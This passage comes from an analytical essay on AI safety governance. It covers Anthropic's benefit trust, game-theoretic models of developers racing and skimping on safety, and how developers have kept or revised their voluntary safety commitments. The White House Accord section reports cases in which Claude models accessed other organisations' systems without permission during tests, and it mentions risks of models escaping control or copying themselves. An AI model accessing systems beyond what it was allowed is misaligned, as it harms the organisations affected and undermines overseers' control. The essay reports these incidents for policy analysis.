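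The trustees can replace directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It is also unclear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees now elect their own successors to one-year terms.

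The people who designed the Trust faced the same tension that runs through Schmidt and Barrett's case for institutions that can learn. In announcing it, Anthropic wrote that the arrangement should not be easy to undo, but that people rarely get something like this right the first time. As a compromise, the designers included a failsafe that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the arrangement as outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) how this works and note that the required supermajority rises over time.

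Fried considers this failsafe the best feature of the design. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in one direction without going too far, so they are less likely to provoke a revolt like the one at OpenAI. But in a catastrophe, trustees may need to go further than investors will accept. If a model is both dangerous and enormously profitable, investors will object most strongly when the trustees most need to hold firm.

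The prospectus of October 2026 also gives the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz reads this as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which he thinks is more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will move to staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left, which makes a quick takeover harder. The structure does much more to stop outside shareholders from overriding the founders than to protect the public if the founders judge badly. Nobody has yet seen the trustees and the founders disagree in public over a model.

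### Public rules that one person can undo

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the voluntary pledges of July 2023, told Sanger that the administration had recognised that pledges alone would not be enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The testing institute that the order created remains in the Commerce Department under another name, but Sanger calls it "a bit player."

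Anthropic created its Trust in the same year as the order, and the Trust still exists, so one company's share structure has outlasted a presidential order. A statute would have been harder to remove, because Trump would have needed votes in Congress. How long a rule lasts seems to depend less on whether it is public or private than on how many separate parties must agree to change it and whether any of them gains by refusing.

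Government decisions can also rest with a few people. Two state attorneys general settled the terms on which OpenAI could restructure, and a small number of federal officials exercised wide discretion over models in 2026. The calculation for the six-person committee applies to their offices too. Sometimes the same people move between government and AI developers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of Anthropic's first five trustees, then worked at the federal AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

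Governments have one advantage over company structures: the public can vote against a president or lobby a legislator, but can't vote out a company's trustees. As Anthropic observed in 2023, the public also has no contract with an AI company and so no way to charge it for the harm it might cause.

### What one officer's refusal can prove

Two Cold War episodes are the usual counterexamples to the claim that individuals matter little. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. By the usual account, firing it needed the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused and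 persuaded Savitsky to surface.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites.

The argument requires only that either man's choice noticeably changed the odds of nuclear war, which seems likely. Neither story proves that one man prevented a war. Much of the first story comes from Orlov's memory, and historians dispute how close Savitsky came to firing. In the second, Petrov controlled no missiles, and the leaders above him might also have doubted the warning.

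Defenders of institutions can point out that the Soviet military put both men in their positions. Arkhipov's "no" counted because a rule required his consent, and Petrov's judgement counted because somebody had placed a person between the satellites and the leadership. But the rule did not determine what Arkhipov would say, and the same navy had sent a nuclear weapon to sea with exhausted officers who could not reach Moscow.

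The better reply is that relying on the right person being on duty is unsafe. If that happens in nine crises out of ten, the chance of getting through ten crises is about 35%. An institution can improve those odds by requiring several people to agree before anyone does something irreversible. If each of three officers has a 10% chance of wrongly consenting, independently of the others, all three will wrongly consent one time in a thousand.

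AI developers are in the opposite position, because any of the six can go ahead alone. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so recklessly, the chance that at least one does is 47%. A safety committee or a stubborn executive can block a reckless decision within one company, as Arkhipov did on his submarine, but only a public authority with the power to refuse could do so across the industry. That authority would need its own protection against a single mistaken official.

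### Which parts of the argument survive

The collective action argument holds up best, because even a very powerful executive decides for only one company. Persistence still favours public institutions when several parties with different interests must agree to change a rule, which is usually true of statutes but not of executive orders or most safety frameworks. The state's greater scale helps when officials are willing to compel a company and know enough to do it well. The reply about tiny probabilities still distinguishes governments from ordinary voters and donors, but not from the few people who run frontier developers.

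All of this is consistent with institutional longtermism, which does not require institutions to be public. If a company is an institution, we should also judge its charter and share classes by their long-term effects. An investor who votes on Anthropic's Trust, or an attorney general who negotiates with OpenAI, has as much reason as a legislator to think about the next century.

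## When does competition stop a developer from paying for safety?

In the calculations about six developers, each company had a 10% chance of acting recklessly, for reasons left unexplained. The usual explanation is competition. Precautions take money and time, so a developer that takes them may lose to one that doesn't. Models built by economists and game theorists help to show when competition has that effect, when companies would be careful anyway, and how heavy a penalty must be to change their choice.

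### A race that rewards skimping

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%, however careful the other teams were.

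A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e measures its hostility to the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ, the ceiling on capability, is high, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

If five fully hostile teams compete with µ = 2 and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. When everyone's safety level is 0.4, winning is worth 0.4 more to the team than losing, so the higher chance of winning gains it 0.002. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster if it wins, so it also loses 0.002. The gain equals the loss, so no team benefits from changing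 its safety level alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. In general, the teams settle at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

All five teams have cut their precautions by the same amount, so each still has a one-in-five chance of winning, but they now face a 60% chance of disaster. Each team would be better off if a rule could hold them all at full safety. In this model, even a selfish developer therefore has reason to want a binding rule.

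The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility increase the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to cut back on safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.3.

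But extra teams can reduce the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

The finding about knowledge raises a problem for laws that make developers disclose their progress. But each team in this model chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to the others. The model also leaves out disasters caused by a losing team, which matter a great deal if everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

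### When regulation helps, and when it slows useful work

In that model, arriving sooner has no value in itself. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, considered cases where speed is sometimes worth the risk. In their basic version, two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, for example at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

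Developers in the model follow one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous one. They don't need to calculate the best strategy, because they tend to copy developers who are doing well. The researchers work out which strategy spreads through the population.

Suppose the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only if they avoid a disaster. If the probability of disaster is p, their expected result is 1.5(1 − p), compared with 1 for the safe pair. Both developers do better by being safe when p is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it competes with a safe one.

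When the risk is between 33% and 78%, both developers would do better if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour still prevails. Regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, it slows development when speed would benefit both developers, and above 78%, they are careful without it. With more developers in the race, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks because a single unsafe developer can win.

When the prize is distant, income along the way and the chance of being caught matter more, and most developers behave safely. A regulator can then be too strict, and Han and colleagues find that under some conditions it should encourage more risk-taking.

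These thresholds are a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, so a one-in-three chance of disaster can look acceptable. Suppose, as an illustration, that in a disaster outsiders also lose ten times what the two developers would earn by being safe. Speed is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 4%. If outsiders lose a thousand times those earnings, the limit is 0.05%. Outsiders may also gain from faster progress, such as earlier medical discoveries, which would raise the limit. A rule can still do more harm than good, but over a much smaller range of risks when many people could die.

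### Why pledges need a punishment

A regulator who doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can't tell which range it is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed letting developers choose whether to make a binding agreement with each other. Anyone who breaks the agreement is punished, but anyone who openly refuses to join is not. The developers now have five strategies:

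- pledge to be safe and keep the pledge, but leave punishment to others
- refuse to pledge, but act safely anyway
- pledge and then cheat
- refuse to pledge and race openly
- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner who cheats

A punisher slows down a developer that breaks its pledge, but also slows itself. Punishers race whenever the other side refuses to pledge, so a developer can't easily beat them by refusing. When the risk is low, open racers take over, which is the better result for the developers. In the lower part of the dilemma range, punishers take over and keep each other acting safely. At higher risks, developers act safely without a pledge.

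If punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. The model therefore doesn't show that a promise is enough. Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts to enforce these agreements, but most of frontier developers' commitments carry no agreed penalty.

The freedom to refuse is also less attractive when a disaster would hurt everyone. When a developer races openly, punishers race too, which protects their share of the prize but increases the danger.

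### How large does a penalty have to be?

In the 2019 model, a developer caught working unsafely loses its income for that round. In the main example of a close race, that income is at most 4, while the final prize, spread over the whole race, is worth 100 per round. This difference probably explains why detection has little effect. Han and colleagues' results for close races stayed the same even when they made the penalty last for all later rounds.

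An example with two developers, A and B, shows what a penalty has to achieve. The numbers are invented and give each company's profit in billions of dollars, before any penalties or losses from a disaster.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 60 |
| A cuts corners | A 60, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners leaves A $10 billion better off if B is careful and $20 billion better off if B cuts corners too, so A cuts corners whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with $30 billion instead of the $50 billion it would have had if both had been careful.

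Now suppose an authority fines anyone it catches. A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cutting corners.

If the chance of detection is 10%, a fine of more than $100 billion makes A stay careful as long as B does. The fine has to exceed $200 billion to make A careful regardless of what B does. Between those amounts there are two stable outcomes, one in which both companies are careful and one in which neither is. A fine in that range could keep both companies careful if they already are, but it might not make them careful if they aren't.

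Better inspection can deter carelessness just as a bigger fine can. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the two thresholds fall to $20 billion and $40 billion. Lower thresholds matter because a company can't pay more than it has, and after a catastrophe there may be no functioning court to collect the fine. Penalties therefore need to apply to careless conduct before any harm occurs. Even if detection were certain, it would take more than 10,000 fines at SB 53's maximum of $1 million to outweigh A's smaller gain.

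The penalty can be a loss of speed instead of money, as it is in the 2021 model. This takes away the advantage the cheating developer was trying to gain. A regulator who can delay an AI system's release has a similar power, and doesn't need to estimate what the head start was worth.

### What a developer would lose in its own disaster

A disaster would also hurt the company that caused it. Suppose A's owners have a stake worth $300 billion, and cutting corners adds four percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys it. The expected loss is $12 billion, which is enough to keep A careful if B is careful, but not if B cuts corners. If cutting corners adds only one point, the expected loss is $3 billion, and A cuts corners whatever B does. The public has much more to lose from a 1% chance of mass death, but A counts only its own losses, so self-interest is a weak safeguard against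 disasters that are unlikely but enormous.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when the potential losses from a disaster are enough to make competing firms slow down. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

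The outcome depends on how high the risk of disaster is. In one numerical example, firms that start level can't sustain a safe pace if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 on the model's scale. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and non-stop racing by both firms no longer is. Between 0.5 and 1, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At a rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down earns about 1.5% less if it slows down for a while than if it keeps racing. Even when the risk is high, restraint can fail if the firms start too far ahead of safety research, because the leader would have to wait too long.

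So competition doesn't always make firms reckless, and two firms can restrain each other without a law or any concern for the public. But they have to recognize the danger. The model assumes they know exactly where the safe limit is, and no frontier developer knows that.

Developers also have to be able to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the middle range, a long delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible can make pacing impossible, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. The finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous concerns a different kind of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind may tempt a team to skimp on safety, while knowing that a rival will quickly notice and respond gives it a reason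 not to. A disclosure rule could easily have both effects.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful about self-interest. It models a winner-takes-all race in which a catastrophe hurts the winner and the losers equally. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so even a huge catastrophe deters nobody. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever others do, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. The two papers differ on whether one side's restraint can change what the other side does, which algebra alone can't settle.

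Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. It also puts the value of all three labs at risk, but bears only its own share of the potential loss. Gan calculates that the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In this model, a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint value would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

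The finding that a common rule reduces risk is more credible than the size of the reduction. The 75% starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule cuts the risk to about 4%. The rule in the main case would leave labs only 0.06% of their computing power for research on new capabilities, which is close to a ban. If the rule can delay completion by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

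The model illustrates why a rule about safety spending may reduce risk less than expected. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the racing labs also put more into capabilities, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. He argues that, for the same reason, the White House Accord, which doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race even if its audits reduce some of the danger.

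### When can a small group manage without a law?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason for optimism that a small group may provide something that benefits all its members. Large groups usually need compulsion or private rewards to do this, because each member can leave the cost to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to gain by paying the whole cost itself. Even if none does, members can notice who isn't contributing and respond.

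Suppose a piece of safety research costs $10 billion and saves the industry $30 billion in expected losses. If six developers share the benefit equally, each gets $5 billion and none will pay for the research alone. If one of them gets half the benefit, it gains $15 billion and will pay even if the other five contribute nothing.

Olson's argument works well for research that everyone can use. It works less well for restraint, because one developer can't be careful on behalf of the others. In Gan's main case, when one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35% in response. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

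A small group can still agree to be careful together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make this more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in the table above. Developers cooperate more readily if they gain a lot when all are careful (the 50), lose little when they are careful and a rival isn't (the 10), gain little by cheating (the 60), and suffer badly when everyone cheats (the 30). The fifth condition is trust, meaning how likely each developer thinks the others are to be careful.

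In the original table, A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, so trusting B makes no difference. Trust starts to matter when A counts the $12 billion it expects to lose by adding to the risk of disaster. A is then better off being careful if it is more than 80% sure that B will be careful too. If A's profit from cutting corners while B is careful drops from $60 billion to $55 billion, A needs to be only about 53% sure. A modest change in incentives can therefore make a promise to be careful much easier to believe.

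Developers can influence some of these numbers themselves. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, stronger incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. They also point out that being first isn't always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. If that is true of AI, a company gains less from skimping on safety than it does in these models.

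Ordinary business pressures also encourage safety. Customers may avoid a dangerous product, and a company that releases one risks lawsuits and a damaged reputation. But customers can't easily judge how safe an advanced AI system is, and many of the people it could harm never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare these bystanders to pedestrians at risk from a car with faulty brakes.

A public authority can supply some of the missing conditions by inspecting everyone and punishing cheats. Developers may also need its permission to cooperate, since agreements among competitors can raise problems under competition law. Gan notes that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise such problems, though he distinguishes agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices.

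### How people play the game

None of these models is fitted to records of how frontier developers have behaved. They mostly assume that developers pursue payoffs consistently, or copy others who do, and they reduce safety to a single number. They also tend to assume that enforcement agencies work as intended, although a real agency may lack staff or examine the wrong evidence.

Experiments with people test at least one of the assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a typical game, in which two companies choose each round between a safe move that advances them by 1 and an unsafe one that advances them by 1.5. From the fifth round onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe moves earn more in every round but add to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026),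 participants often chose the unsafe move even when that risk could reach 90%, and more often when they were behind.

This is some evidence that personal risk doesn't reliably make people careful in a race. But the players had much less at stake than a company or a life, and they had no colleagues, regulators or safety staff to argue with them. Askell and colleagues doubt that real companies are motivated only by profit, and they assume this mainly to examine a bad case. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects its rivals to care only about profit has less reason to trust their promises or keep its own.

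## Have developers kept their safety promises?

Rivals have more reason to trust a developer's promise if it kept its earlier ones. Since 2023 the leading companies have made enough safety promises for outsiders to check, and they have a much better record on those that require little sacrifice. They have generally tested their models and published reports on them. Fewer can show that they protect their models from theft, and several have weakened or dropped the promise to stop work on a model they can't make safe.

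### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel the commitments.

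Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to a model's weights to staff who need them. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving a point only if the company's own published material showed that it had taken the step in question. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

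The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for safety practice, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. xAI had not signed, so it has no score.

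Results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | All 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
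| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The 92% score for marking AI-made content overstates how well the companies did, because those that make no audio or images automatically got full scores. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also help advertise the models.

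For catastrophic risk, testing and the protection of model weights matter most, and most companies showed little evidence of either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for all the dangers listed in the commitments, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. None of the four frontier developers in the table got full marks for protecting weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score on that commitment as 23% in their results but 17% in their abstract, apparently because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 100% in one and zero in the other.

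A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, so Meta may have scored zero because its security was poor or because it didn't disclose its practices. The scoring can also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere.

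The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. A company that had always tested its models earned the same points as one that started because it had promised to. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. They recommend that future commitments state what counts as keeping them, suit the kind of company making them, and require public evidence.

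### What companies promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, made a more demanding set of promises. The number of signatories later rose to twenty. Each company agreed to have a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

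Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a June 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. Later counts will be weaker evidence of whether companies keep their promises, because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

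That is a poor result, since a company could keep this promise by writing a document and the deadline had passed ten months earlier. How much it matters for catastrophic risk depends on which companies are missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published frameworks, so the gap matters less if the risk comes mainly from the most advanced models, and more if any of the other eight can build a model dangerous enough to cause a disaster.

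In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, also made a domestic pledge to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed the tests. As with the American companies' security, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise privately or ignored it.

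### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on them by an author who had helped to develop the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The primer works through an example about weapons.

The "if" is a capability the developer chooses in advance as a tripwire. In the example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no expertise in the subject.

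Under the "then" clause, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means halting development when warning signs appear.

Researchers can't directly test whether a model has reached the tripwire, because they would have to ask volunteers to build and release a weapon. They could give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such experiments are slow and expensive. As of 2024, developers mostly used quicker tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is probably well short of the tripwire, though it may have failed only because the testers didn't know how to bring out its full ability. A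 good result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar answers. Developers can allow for these errors by introducing the safeguards once a model is close to the tripwire.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold at which it had promised stricter protections, so it released the model with those protections as a precaution. It tightened security around the weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers. The written promise affected the release, but the safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to choose between keeping the promise and releasing the model.

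If-then commitments are also politically attractive because people who think a dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can both agree to them. The second group expects the commitments to require little more than testing.

The early frameworks differed in how firmly they committed companies to stopping. In its first version, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that it still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, or further develop one still rated above "high". Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development as needed. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it left safeguards to be chosen case by case.

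The Carnegie author advocated this approach but did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought the commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation while companies learned what worked. To protect careful companies, he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause allowing a developer to stop complying if a rival that ignored such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

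### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their promises

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

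The case for this exception depends on the type of danger. If anyone can already use a rival's model to help build a weapon, a second model with weaker safeguards may add little risk, because a terrorist needs only one. But every extra model adds to the risk that one will escape human control and cause a disaster.

The exception also makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on a less careful rival's. OpenAI's other conditions limit how far it could lower its safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If every developer adopted a similar clause and judged itself leniently, each could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than the worst company's while standards fell across the industry.

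Anthropic, which had published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, made a larger change in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems.

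Models of competition give this reason some support, but in Gan's model, one lab's restraint still lowered the chance of catastrophe even though its rivals kept going. Anthropic can still pause if it wants to, as it did later in 2026, but it gave up a stated rule that its staff, rivals and critics could hold it to.

METR's policy director called the revision "more evidence that society is not prepared" for AI's potential catastrophic risks. The director was especially concerned about abandoning binary thresholds, which a model has either crossed or not. Without them, the director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger could rise gradually without any single step seeming large enough to justify stopping.

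In Anthropic's favour, it changed the promise openly, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance. But a company that can rewrite its promises will rarely need to break them, so counting broken promises makes voluntary commitments look more reliable than they are.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Companies set those thresholds themselves, so Anthropic might be able to argue that it still complies. The Seoul commitments did not appoint anyone to settle such a dispute.

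A promise that a company later weakens can still do some good if legislators copy it first. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies' frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. The Carnegie author had hoped for something like this, though he expected outside audits and formal standards to mature before regulators acted. California passed its law before they had matured, and the law doesn't require an audit.

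### An independent index finds weaker limits

Other companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic have also retreated. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to a Korean newspaper report on the index, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the "red lines" at which they had said they would halt development. The institute fears that this will pressure other companies to lower their standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies were backing away from their promise to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

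Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and what the index calls existential safety. Anthropic did best with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company earned an A in any category. The reviewers judged the companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

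These grades measure how good a company's safety work is, while Wang and colleagues measured whether a company could show that it had done what it promised. A company could keep a weak promise and still fail the index. The reviewers also used information from the companies, and xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey, so missing information may partly explain the failing grades. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index's framework didn't suit its approach.

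The institute is not neutral either. Its president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary safety promises are not enough. But readers can check what it found about red lines without trusting its grading, by comparing the old and new versions of a published framework.

### The White House Accord

An if-then commitment specifies what a company must do when a model becomes dangerous. The White House Accord of September 2026 mostly specifies who should be watching. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

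1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
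4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The clause on hacking followed Anthropic's report of four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and disclosures by OpenAI and Meta of incidents of their own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

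Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. Breaking it carries no legal penalty, and the National Law Review points out that it puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance. It sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and it does not require companies to publish the audit results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem, so it has no equivalent of the promise to stop, which had been the strongest part of the Seoul commitments.

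Experts disagreed about how much the Accord would achieve. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the hacking incidents, whose consequences he expects to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks.

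The Accord repeats several weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It doesn't define what counts as an adequate control. It makes the same request of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as of Anthropic. Above all, it still doesn't require companies to show the public what they have done.

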